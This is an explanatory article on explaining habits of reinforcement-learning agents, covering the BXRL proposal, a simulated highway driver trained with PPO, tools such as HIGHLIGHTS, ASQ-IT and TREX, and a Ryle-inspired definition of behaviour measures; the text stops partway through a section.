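# Behaviour-Level and Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

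## Reinforcement-learning agents and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Its designers choose the reward but not the resulting behaviour, which can surprise them. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain why these agents act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject.

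Most of that work explains a single decision, a single run or the agent's whole way of acting. A newer question is how to explain a habit that appears across many runs. *BXRL* (Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning; Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) states this problem formally and proposes how to adapt three existing methods to it, but does not implement the adaptations.

One of their motivating examples is a fire at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots travel over a grid of storage bins. Three of the robots collided in July 2021 and caused the fire. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), nobody was injured and the damage covered less than 1% of the grid. Engadget's *A robot collision sparked a fire at the UK's top online grocer* (2021) added that the robots pass within five millimetres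 of each other, and repeated the company's remark to CNN that "we basically play chicken with them". Rachum and colleagues argue that this recurring pattern of near misses needs explaining more than the one crash does.

The warehouse is a weak example of a learned habit, though. In *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine Ingenia, Paul Clarke, then Ocado's technology chief, said the site could not work if the robots were autonomous and dodged one another. A central system plans many moves ahead and clears each robot to enter a particular location. The close passes were therefore part of the design, and none of these accounts shows that reinforcement learning produced them.

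Rachum (2026), in *Research update*, a newsletter written while the paper was in progress, imagines a robot that should walk straight but limps, and an owner who wants to know why. Rachum came to this question through a real multi-agent experiment in which the agents were not reciprocating, and it was unclear whether the environment gave them any incentive to.

### A driving task and the basic terms

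The running example is a simulated highway. Farama Foundation's *Highway* documents the original task, and Rachum and colleagues rewrote it as a faster package, *HighJax*. The agent drives one car, the ego vehicle, on a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles. Fixed algorithms drive the others, so only the agent learns.

Time is divided into timesteps, one per second in the original. At each timestep the agent receives an **observation**, the information it can use to choose an action. On the highway this is a 5×5 matrix: one row for the ego vehicle and one for each of four close vehicles, with columns for presence, position along the road (x), position across it (y), and speed in each direction. Rachum and colleagues took the example below from a training run. Its values are normalised, and the rows for the other vehicles are relative to the ego vehicle.

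| Vehicle | Presence | x | y | x-speed | y-speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego | 1 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.259 | 0 |
| Other 1 | 1 | 0.010 | −0.500 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Other 2 | 1 | −0.026 | −0.250 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Other 3 | 1 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Other 4 | 1 | 0.131 | −0.750 | −0.003 | 0 |

The third of the other vehicles has a relative y of 0, so it is in the ego vehicle's lane. It is a short way ahead and moving at nearly the same speed. The agent sped up and crashed two timesteps later.

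An observation usually contains less than the full **state** of the environment. The highway's state includes every vehicle on the road and the lane and speed that the ego vehicle is currently aiming for. The matrix has no column for the target lane or the target speed.

An **action** is what the agent chooses in response. There are five on the highway: LEFT, IDLE, RIGHT, FASTER and SLOWER. LEFT and RIGHT change the target lane, FASTER and SLOWER raise and lower the target speed among 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, and IDLE keeps both as they are. Low-level controllers then steer and accelerate to meet these targets.

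The agent acts according to its **policy**, π(a|o), which gives the probability of each action a given the observation o. For the matrix above, a policy might give FASTER a probability of 0.6 and divide the other 0.4 among the remaining four actions. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters, θ.

An **episode** is one run of the task from start to finish. A highway episode ends at a collision or when time runs out, which in *HighJax* is after 40 timesteps by default. A **trajectory** is the ordered record of an episode's observations, actions and rewards. A **rollout** is the process of running a policy in the environment to collect trajectories.

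The reward at each timestep t of the highway task is

$$r_t = -1\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}] + 0.4\,\tilde v_t + 0.1\,\tilde\ell_t$$

The first term is −1 if the car collides at that timestep and 0 otherwise. The speed term ṽ runs from 0 at 20 metres per second or less to 1 at 30 or more, and the lane term ℓ̃ runs from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. A car driving at 30 metres per second in the rightmost lane therefore earns 0.5 per timestep.

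What the agent tries to maximise is the **return**, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is 0.95 by default in *HighJax*, so a reward ten timesteps away counts for about 60% of its face value. The **value** of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it on average, V(o) = E[G_t | o_t = o]. The **advantage** of an action is how much better things went than that expectation:

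$$A_t = G_t - V(o_t)$$

If the agent presses FASTER in a state where the expected return is 5 and gets a return of 6, the advantage is +1. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

Comparing two idealised drivers in the right-hand lane shows why a trained driver might be reckless. One holds 20 metres per second for all 40 timesteps without crashing, for a discounted return of about 1.74. The other drives at 30 metres per second from the start and crashes at the sixth timestep. Its return is higher, at about 1.88, even though the crash subtracts one point and ends the episode. Real agents face messier choices, and a good one can drive fast and survive, but the −1 crash penalty does not make safety dominate the reward.

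The result also depends on details that look cosmetic, such as how the reward is scaled. For benchmarking, Rachum and colleagues report a rescaled reward, (r + 1)/1.5, which lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, even the slow driver earns 0.73 for each timestep it survives, and the fast driver would have to last until the 21st timestep to beat the slow one.

### How PPO changes a policy

Many algorithms can train a policy, but proximal policy optimisation (PPO) matters most for what follows. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks it among the most popular algorithms for on-policy learning, in which the agent learns from data that its current policy has just collected. Newer work, including *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026),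 still builds on it.

PPO works in rounds. At the start of a round the algorithm freezes the current policy, π_old, and runs it in the environment to collect a batch of experience. It then estimates an advantage for every action in the batch, with the help of a second learned function that predicts value. Next it adjusts the policy's parameters over several passes through the batch. Finally it throws the batch away, and the adjusted policy collects the next one. (Schulman and colleagues use "epoch" for a single pass through the batch, while Rachum and colleagues use it for the batch itself. "Round" avoids the clash.)

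The difficulty is that a batch only says something about policies close to the one that collected it. Several passes over the same data can push the policy so far that the advantage estimates no longer apply. PPO's remedy is to watch the ratio between the new and old probability of each action taken,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

and to maximise a clipped objective:

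$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave FASTER a probability of 0.30 in a situation where it turned out well. Raising that probability increases this record's contribution to the objective until the probability reaches 0.36, where the clipped term stops growing. If FASTER had turned out badly, lowering the probability would improve the objective only down to 0.24. The clip removes the incentive to go further, but other records in the batch can still move the probability past these limits, because all of them share the same network.

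Clipping makes a large difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than the random policy, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

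They also tested a different restraint, a penalty on the **KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the old and new policies. It did somewhat worse than clipping, at 0.74 in its best setting, but KL divergence is worth understanding in its own right, since it is the standard way to say how far apart two policies are. For one observation it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}$$

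and one averages this over many observations. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly and grows as they separate. To get a feel for the scale, imagine a policy that splits evenly between two actions and then shifts to 60–40. The divergence is about 0.02, which is also roughly what Schulman and colleagues measured after the first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot. The order of the two policies matters. If the new policy gives zero probability to something the old one sometimes did, the divergence is infinite, whereas an action that only the new policy takes does no such damage.

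Rachum and colleagues trained a PPO driver on the highway and deliberately slowed its training to a divergence of 0.0005 per round (in the two-action example, a shift from 50% to under 52%). Over the first million timesteps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million timesteps, the rate was 0.85. Then the agent began to speed up, and collisions increased again. They suggest that the agent gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the extra crashes, which fits the arithmetic above.

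### Explanation target and explanation source

That reading is already an informal explanation. The philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished the *explanandum*, the phenomenon to be explained, from the *explanans*, the information that explains it. Rachum and colleagues call them the **explanation target** and the **explanation source**. In their account of the highway run, the target is the late rise in collisions and the source is the reward.

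The target of an explanation can vary independently of what is used to explain it. One could explain the single decision to press FASTER in the matrix above by the features the agent observed, such as the gap to the car ahead, or by the training experience that made FASTER likely in such situations. One could also use training experience to explain a much larger target, such as the policy's average return. A target may also include a contrast. In "why speed up rather than slow down?", speeding up is the *fact* and slowing down is the *foil*.

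Freiesleben and König (2023) point out in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that the connection between source and target may be only an association, but that people usually want a causal one, in which the source makes a difference to the target. Causal links are harder to establish. For the highway driver, the direct test would be to cut the speed reward, retrain, and see whether the late collisions disappear. The published explanation instead rests on the learning curves of a single run.

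Freiesleben and König also criticize explainable AI as a whole. In the typical paper they describe, researchers note that models are opaque, present some formalism, show attractive pictures, and beat rival methods on a benchmark they invented themselves, but never state what the "explanation" is for. They argue that an explanation's purpose determines its target, and that much of the field's confusion arises because nobody has made the target clear. For example, explaining a model's prediction differs from explaining the thing in the world that it predicts. For a highway-driving agent, "why does the agent speed up here?" is a question about the policy, while "why does speeding up here end in a crash?" is about traffic.

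They chose not to name offending papers, so we cannot tell from their essay how common the fault is. But the fault matters because two methods with different unstated targets can give different answers about the same agent without either being wrong, and there is then no sensible way to compare them.

Rachum and colleagues see the same problem in reinforcement learning with the word "behavior". Papers on explaining an agent's behaviour do not define it, and some use the word to mean the policy. They propose explaining the habit itself, expressed as a number computed from the policy.

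## What explanations of one action, one episode or a whole policy leave out

A new explanation target is worth having only if the existing ones cannot serve the same purpose. Rachum and colleagues combined the classifications in three surveys, including the one by Saulières, and identified five existing targets. The table shows how many of the surveyed papers aim at each. The sample questions are modelled on those of Rachum and colleagues but concern the highway driver.

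| Explanation target | Sample question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the car speed up at timestep 12 of episode 40? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which moments of episode 40 led to the crash? | 11 |
| Policy | How does the driver choose its actions in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the driver trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | How did training make the policy what it is? | 17 |

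Actions and policies account for 297 of the 328 entries. The counts are rough because some papers never state their target, so readers have to infer it. The borders between targets are also partly a matter of convention. Saulières recognises only policies, sequences and actions, and files 88 papers on "interpretable policies" under policy. These papers either build a readable policy, such as a decision tree, or approximate an opaque policy with a readable one. A decision tree also explains each action through the branches that lead to it, but Saulières treats the tree as the main result and the action explanation as a by-product.

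### The argument from recurring patterns

Rachum and colleagues argue that none of the five targets fits a habit. The core of their argument has three premises:

1. What puzzles the observer is a pattern that recurs over many episodes.
2. An explanation of one instance may depend on the circumstances of that instance, and so may not hold for the others.
3. An explanation of the whole policy covers everything the agent does, and most of that has nothing to do with the pattern.

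If these are right, we cannot rely on an explanation of an action, a trajectory or a policy to explain the pattern.

The driver that pressed FASTER behind another car and crashed illustrates premise 2. Suppose a method correctly reports that the agent sped up because a car beside it in the next lane kept it from moving over. If the agent tailgates just as often when that lane is empty, the report doesn't help explain the habit, even though it is true of this crash. For premise 3, Rachum and colleagues point out that a warehouse robot with a dangerous habit may be excellent at stacking boxes and scanning barcodes. An account of its whole policy has to cover those skills too.

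Premise 2 is only that an explanation *may* not hold elsewhere. If a robot limps because one motor is weak, an explanation of any single step could identify the motor, and it would hold for every other step. But checking that it holds for the other steps requires examining them too, which means investigating the pattern.

Rachum and colleagues reject the objective and learning targets for a different reason, which is that these targets are not directed at the agent's actions. This part of the argument is mostly about classification. The reward and the course of training can help explain a habit, as in their account of the late collisions on the highway, but only as explanation sources.

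### A repeated song and a limping robot

Rachum and colleagues test the argument on an imaginary music recommender with access to millions of songs. It works well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* by the band Europe in response to 10% of queries. The operators would urgently want to know why. But if they ask about one of those occasions, they may get a perfectly good explanation, such as that the listener wanted 1980s rock, without learning why the recommender plays the song so often.

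How well the example supports the argument depends on where the 10% comes from. Suppose the recommender gives the song a probability of 0.1 whatever the query. Then an operator who looks at the action probabilities, and not just at the song that played, can spot the problem in a single observation, because an even split across a catalogue of a million songs would give each one a probability of one in a million. The example supports the argument if the recommender instead always picks the same song for a given query, and *The Final Countdown* is a passable choice for every query that triggers it. In that case no single decision looks wrong, and only a count over many queries reveals the fault.

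The limping robot is a different kind of example because a limp involves many movements. Rachum gives three reasons why explaining a single movement would not help. Each movement may make sense on its own even though the walk as a whole does not. The robot limps in many conditions, so one instance may be unrepresentative. Pointing at a movement also does not convey what is surprising about it. Rachum compares this to asking someone who has just punched another person "why did you do that?" and hearing that there was no room for a kick. The reply explains why the person punched rather than kicked, when the question was obviously about why they attacked at all.

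These problems have different remedies. An explanation of a trajectory can cover all the movements in a walk. The misunderstanding about the punch arises because the foil is unstated, and stating it would fix the problem even for a single action. Only the concern about unrepresentative instances requires explaining behaviour across many episodes.

### Could the existing targets be stretched?

One might object that a good method for explaining single actions is enough if it is used many times. To explain tailgating, for example, one would explain the agent's actions at a thousand moments of tailgating and average the results.

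Explanations that are numerical scores can often be averaged, and for some scores that trace an action to training data the average is exactly right. But averaging can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose a fast car behind the ego vehicle raises the probability of FASTER by 0.3 in the left lane and lowers it by 0.3 in the right lane. If the two situations are equally common, the average effect is zero, even though the car behind changes the probability every time.

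Someone must also decide which moments to average over. If the recommender's operators average only over the occasions when it played *The Final Countdown*, they learn what those occasions have in common. To learn why the rate is 10% and not 1%, they also need the queries for which it played something else. Once they have chosen a set of queries, an action to look for and a weight for each query, they have in effect defined the behaviour. So one can combine explanations of single actions into an explanation of a behaviour, as the objection says, but only after defining that behaviour.

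The other way to extend the existing targets is to explain the policy only in the relevant situations. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system by Hayes and Shah (2017) that lets a user ask when an agent will take a certain action. The system finds a combination of true-or-false conditions that covers most of the relevant states and turns it into text. For the highway driver, the answer might be that it speeds up when there is a car ahead and the next lane is free.

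An answer like this leaves out the boxes and barcodes, but it does not indicate how strong the tendency is. A driver that speeds up in 60% of such situations and one that does so in 95% could get the same answer. The user again has to specify the action and the situations before the system can do anything. Both objections therefore show that much of what is needed to explain habits may already exist, but they do not supply a standard way to specify a habit and its strength.

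### Showing people the right clips

Several existing methods come close to explaining habits. The simplest help people to notice them. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to show viewers what an agent can and cannot do without making them watch hours of play. Their program picks out the states in which the choice of action matters most, according to the agent's own Q-values. Q(s,a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

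$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If a driver expects a return of 5 from IDLE and 1 from LEFT, with the other actions in between, the state's importance is 4. If it expects about 5 from all five actions, the importance is close to zero.

In the experiments, the program ran 50 simulations and kept the five most important states, replacing the least important of them whenever it found a more important one. It showed each state in a clip of 40 states, so that viewers could see what led up to it and what followed. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, which keeps the summary from filling with nearly identical clips.

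Amir and Amir tried this on three agents that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which should play for them. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the worst agent with the best. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers saw the best agent take early risks and concluded that it played badly. This is some evidence for premise 2, because a few genuine clips gave people the wrong idea about how an agent generally acts.

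HIGHLIGHTS is poorly suited to finding a particular habit because the user cannot specify what to look for. It could also miss the habit entirely. If the recommender predicts about the same return for a thousand suitable songs and has no terrible ones among its options, the gap in predicted return is always small and the summary omits *The Final Countdown*. Because HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, it may also rate the moments before a crash as unimportant if a driving agent fails to predict the crash. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not identify the states that people would consider important. They also note that a summary should convey how likely each situation is, which a selection of five extremes does not do.

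*ASQ-IT* lets users choose which clips of the agent they watch. The program runs the agent in advance and stores the recordings. A domain expert writes predicates, which are functions that return true or false for any state, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". The program labels every recorded state with the predicates that hold in it. Users then use drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay constant in between. On the highway, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, at some point is no longer behind one, and ends in lane 4.

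The program turns the request into a formula of temporal logic, which has operators such as F for "eventually" and G for "always". The formula "F behind" means that the car is behind another one at some point in the clip. The program uses the formula to build an automaton, a simple device that reads a recording one state at a time and stops as soon as it reaches the end of a matching clip. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from that point to find where the clip begins. The user watches the matches, refines the request and searches again.

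Amitai and colleagues chose menus after pilot studies in which people typed their requests freely. One request, for the game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river, was "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log". A person can understand this, but it is too vague for a program to search for. The final menus allow 30,000 different requests on the highway and almost 11 billion in Frogger. In two user studies, laypeople could understand and write such requests, and people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults when they used these requests than when they were given a fixed summary.

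The Frogger agent also sometimes moved down, away from its goal, for no apparent reason. A user can ask *ASQ-IT* for clips in which the frog does this even though the road directly ahead is free, which is very close to singling out a behaviour. But *ASQ-IT* returns only clips, so the user still has to work out why the frog moves down.

Rachum and colleagues, who include Amitai, add that *ASQ-IT* does not measure behaviours and that true-or-false predicates cannot express gradual ones. A car two metres behind another and a car twenty metres behind it both count as "behind". One could partly get around this by measuring the share of episodes that contain a match, which rises if the frog retreats in more of them. On the highway, though, this share would measure how often the driver gets close to other cars, not how close it gets.

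### Letting an algorithm find the patterns

Both of those tools require a person to notice the pattern. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm to find patterns in recorded trajectories and then assign individual actions to them. They were responding to *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), which traces an agent's decisions to whole trajectories in its training data. They argue that a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours, which makes it an imprecise explanation.

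The method first uses a neural network called a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder) to summarise each point in a sequence of states and actions, together with what came before it, as a vector. The network then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a limited list it learns during training. Another part of the network is trained to predict the next states from these entries, so the entries have to preserve what matters about the movement. A long recording becomes a string of codes, such as 7, 7, 3, 3, 3, 12.

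Similar movements can still end up with different codes, so the algorithm groups the codes. It builds a graph with one node for each code. Two codes should have a strong connection if one often follows the other or if their vectors are similar. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connection strengths, and the largest gap between the eigenvalues determines the number of groups. Rishav and colleagues call each group a behaviour.

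The version of the paper from March 2025 gives the strength of the connection from code i to code j as

$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

where the count is the normalised frequency with which j follows i, and λ sets how much the distance between the vectors matters. As printed, codes that are *further apart* get a stronger connection. That is the opposite of the stated aim, so the formula probably has a wrong sign.

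To explain an action, Rishav and colleagues train one policy on the entire dataset and a separate imitator on each group's segments. They check which imitator comes closest to what the policy did. Suppose the policy gives LEFT a probability of 0.7 and RIGHT 0.3, while the imitator for group A gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and the imitator for group B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The mismatch, measured as cross-entropy, is 0.63 for A and 1.64 for B, so they attribute the action to A. This answers the question Rachum and colleagues phrase as "what behavior is this action part of?" The action is the explanation target here, and the behaviour is the source.

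The March 2025 version covers three environments, with data from agents that had reached at most a third of the best performance:

| Environment | Codebook size | Groups found | Examples of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot | 128 | 10 | Leaping and accelerating; falling with recovery; initial states |
| A grid world with lava and two goals | 16 | 12 | Crossing lava; stuck at a wall; transition stage |
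| Seaquest, a submarine game | 128 | 10 | Filling oxygen; moving left; agent killed |

Some of these labels describe recognisable behaviours, but "agent killed" is an event and "initial states" is a position in the recording. Several groups in the grid world and in Seaquest have labels that amount to "exploration". People named the groups afterwards by looking at the clips, and it can be hard to do this consistently. The paper describes one HalfCheetah group as running on the hind legs in one place and on the front legs in another.

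This version also had little evidence that actions go to the right group, and most of it was example frames. The evidence is stronger in the version published later in 2025, where Rishav and colleagues report results in four environments and say that their method beat trajectory-level alternatives on fidelity, human preference and the coherence of the groups.

### Removing a pattern to see what changes

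Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, go further by asking what a discovered pattern does for the agent. They study agents with two objectives that can conflict. Their HalfCheetah, for example, earns one return for speed and another for saving energy, and a user sets the weights, such as 0.5 for each. Long leaps are fast but use more energy than short strides.

For each of three weightings, they run a trained expert agent for 25 episodes of up to 500 timesteps, with a 5% chance of a random action at each timestep. They cut the recordings into segments of 20 timesteps that overlap by 5. The expert's own network converts each segment into a vector, and the k-means algorithm clusters the vectors. They then train a smaller policy to imitate the expert using all the segments, and one more policy for each cluster with that cluster's segments left out. They take the change in returns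 from leaving out a cluster as a measure of its influence.

Their main score looks for changes that favour one objective over the other. With weights w₁ and w₂, it is

$$\text{RAS} = \lvert w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2 \rvert$$

where ΔR is the fraction of each return that disappears when the cluster does. HalfCheetah with equal weights gave some of the clearest results:

| Training data | Speed return | Change | Energy-saving return | Change |
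|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | – | 2,129 | – |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | +34% | 1,813 | −15% |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | +24% | 2,004 | −6% |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | −29% | 2,360 | +11% |

Rajapakse and colleagues then looked at typical clips. In cluster 0 the robot takes small, slow hops, so it makes sense that a policy trained without them is faster and uses more energy. (They state the reverse in their discussion section, but the table matches the clips.) In cluster 2 the robot takes long, fast strides, and a policy trained without them is slower, as expected. Cluster 1 is harder to explain, because they describe its strides as long and fast too, yet the robot got faster without them.

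The largest single effect was on Swimmer, a swimming robot with the same two objectives as HalfCheetah. With equal weights on the two objectives, removing one cluster cut its speed return by 68%. The next largest was on Ant, a four-legged robot whose two objectives are distance along the x-axis and distance along the y-axis. With 75% of the weight on the y-axis, removing a cluster of fast movement in that direction cut the y-return by 61%. Removing a different cluster, in which the robot did not move, changed both returns by less than 1%.

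Other results were much weaker. With 75% of the weight on speed, removing any one of HalfCheetah's six clusters changed each return by less than 5%. The score can also be close to zero for a cluster that matters a great deal. With equal weights, removing one of Ant's clusters cut the two returns by 14% and 13%, but the score was only 0.004 because both returns fell by similar percentages.

The scores are not comparable across robots either. The Ant and Swimmer scores follow the formula, but the HalfCheetah scores leave out the weights. With the weights included, the top HalfCheetah score falls from 0.488 to 0.244, below the top scores for Swimmer (0.363) and Ant (0.418).

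Noise is a bigger worry. The imitator that learned from all the segments should match the expert, but often it did not. With equal weights, its speed return on HalfCheetah was 10% below the expert's, and its x-axis return on Ant was 17% below. With 25% of the weight on speed, its speed return on Swimmer was 36% above the expert's. Many of the effects that Rajapakse and colleagues attribute to clusters are no larger than these gaps. They also report only one figure for each policy, without showing how much it would vary if they trained the policy again. The drops of 68% on Swimmer and 61% on Ant are probably real, but a change of 5% or 10% is weak evidence of a cluster's effect.

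Unlike the other methods, *TREX* uses an intervention. It removes a pattern from an imitator's training data and retrains the imitator, which gives better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between the pattern and the result. Because the intervention doesn't change the expert's training, it can suggest what a habit contributes to speed or energy use, but not why the expert acquired it.

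### Can a discovered cluster define a behaviour?

If an algorithm can find patterns by itself, people may not need to define behaviours by hand. One could take a cluster, such as the short hops, and measure the strength of that behaviour by the share of an agent's segments that fall into it. A full 500-timestep episode in *TREX* yields 33 segments, so a robot with 11 of them in the cluster would score one third.

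Discovery can reveal habits that nobody thought to look for. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) used PPO to train agents to survive in ForageWorld, a large grid world with predators and scattered food. The agents began each episode with exploratory loops that returned to the starting point, and later moved more directly between the food patches they had found. Nothing in the reward specifically encouraged exploration, and performance curves did not reveal the strategy. The researchers discovered it only by dividing trajectories of tens of thousands of timesteps into segments and analysing the paths.

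Defining a habit by a cluster is problematic because the cluster's boundaries depend on choices that have little to do with the habit. Rishav and colleagues tuned λ until the groups made sense to people, and got a different value for each environment. Rajapakse and colleagues used a standard statistic to choose the number of clusters, and they acknowledge that rarer behaviours can disappear inside a larger cluster. In the Ant cluster where the robot stands still, the plotted segments form at least two separate clumps.

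Even the criterion for grouping trajectories can vary. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Du and Hu, 2026) groups them by the policy that probably generated them. One of its algorithms repeatedly trains an imitator for each group and moves every trajectory to the group whose imitator is most likely to have produced it. This makes sense if the aim is to separate data from several agents. But if one driver tailgates in some episodes and keeps its distance in others, all of its episodes ideally end up in the same group, so the grouping doesn't reveal the tailgating habit.

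Clusters also depend on the data used to form them. Running the algorithm again on a retrained driver would produce new clusters, and cluster 0 might no longer mean the same thing. To check whether retraining had reduced a habit, one would have to freeze the encoder and the cluster boundaries and apply them to both drivers. This would give a number that can be compared across policies, but someone would still have to watch the clips to find out what it measures. It might be "fast driving in the right-hand lane", with tailgating as only part of it. Clustering is therefore most useful when nobody yet knows what to look for. If the user can already describe the habit, as with driving too close to other cars, it is simpler to define it directly.

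## Defining a behaviour and measuring it with a number

To define a habit directly, Rachum and colleagues draw on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of what sort of thing a habit is. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that much of our everyday talk about minds describes dispositions, which are tendencies to do certain things in certain situations. In the example that Rachum and colleagues quote, a smoker is someone "bound or likely to fill, light and draw on a pipe" in the right conditions, so a person can be a smoker while asleep.

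As Place explains in *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999), Ryle treated a statement about a disposition as a conditional, which gives what we should expect to see if certain conditions hold. "This driver tailgates" becomes something like "if this driver comes up behind another car, they probably won't slow down". A policy has the same form, since π(a|o) is the probability that the agent takes action a if it observes o. The analysis therefore carries over easily to reinforcement learning.

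Ryle also warned against treating a way of doing things as one more thing that people do. He imagined a foreigner at a cricket match who can see who bowls, bats and keeps wicket, but not whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do those jobs. Likewise, the highway driver tailgates by choosing FASTER or IDLE at the wrong moments, not by taking a separate TAILGATE action.

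Rachum and colleagues distil four properties of behaviour from Ryle's account:

| Property | Meaning | In the case of tailgating |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | It consists of actions that the agent tends to choose | The driver chooses something other than SLOWER |
| Recurring | It appears in more than one episode | The driver does this in many episodes |
| Graded | It can be strong, weak or anything in between | The driver may fail to slow 10% or 90% of the time |
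| Scoped | Only some situations, or some parts of the action, are relevant | Only timesteps with a car close ahead count |

The scope can also limit which parts of an action count. For example, if the behaviour is a warehouse robot moving too fast towards people, the scope includes the movement of its whole body but not the movement of its gripper.

Ryle distinguished dispositions expressed in one type of action, like smoking, from those expressed in many. The four properties come from the one-action type. Tailgating does not quite fit that type, because a driver can get too close by speeding up, by keeping the same speed behind a slower car, or by changing lanes just behind another car. The counts in the table therefore include every action except SLOWER.

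(Place calls Ryle a behaviourist of a distinctively British sort, while according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* he held none of the main tenets that the word now suggests. Nothing here depends on who is right, because Rachum and colleagues borrow only the analysis of dispositions.)

### Behaviours, events, outcomes and policies

Ryle sorted verbs by the tenses they can take, and the same test helps to separate a behaviour from things easily confused with it. In Place's examples, "Jane is swimming" describes an activity going on now, "Jane swims" describes something she does from time to time, and "Joe struck his fist on the table" describes an event that is over in an instant. A behaviour here is something the driver does from time to time, as in "Jane swims", so "the car tailgates" can be true even when the road ahead of it is empty.

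Pressing FASTER at timestep 12 of episode 40 is an event. A crash is both an event and an outcome, because it results from the driver's actions together with the movements of other cars. A driver can tailgate for a thousand episodes without hitting anything, and a careful driver can crash when another car cuts in. The policy contains all of the driver's tendencies, so two drivers with very different policies can tailgate to the same degree.

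Measuring a disposition specifies what to explain, but does not explain it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that someone can be a financial genius without knowing how banks physically keep track of balances. Similarly, we could know exactly how strongly a driving agent tailgates without knowing what in its training caused this.

### A definition borrowed from evolutionary search

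Rachum and colleagues took their formal definition of behaviour from evolutionary computation, a field in which programs improve through repeated variation and selection. They credit Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley with introducing "behavioral characterization" in 2011. This is a task-specific function that turns a policy into a vector, or list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, the vector might be the coordinates where it stops. Robots with similar vectors count as behaving alike even if their neural networks have little in common, so the search can favour robots that do something new.

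In 2016 Pugh and colleagues described the vector as a set of features that a practitioner selects to define a space of possible behaviours, and Meyerson and colleagues made the characterisation learnable by an algorithm. Conti and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2018. The notation comes from a 2021 paper by Fontaine and Nikolaidis.

Rachum and colleagues put the function to a new use, as an explanation target, and reduce the vector to a single number. A **behaviour measure** is any function

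$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$$

where Π is the set of all policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A larger m(π) means that the policy π shows the behaviour more strongly. "Why does this driver tailgate?" then becomes "why is m(π) high?", which is a question that mathematical tools can work on.

The function takes the policy as input, not the network that implements it, so two networks with different parameters must get the same score if they give the same probabilities for every observation.

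A behaviour can be measured without training the agent on the measure. Designers who reward a two-legged robot for moving forward usually find that it also learns to balance, even though they never defined balance. Rachum and colleagues suggest writing down a measure of balance anyway and using it only to ask questions, while training continues to maximise the return.

### Measures with observations chosen in advance

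There are two main ways to construct a behaviour measure, and every sample measure that Rachum and colleagues list uses the same one. It is a **fixed-observation measure**:

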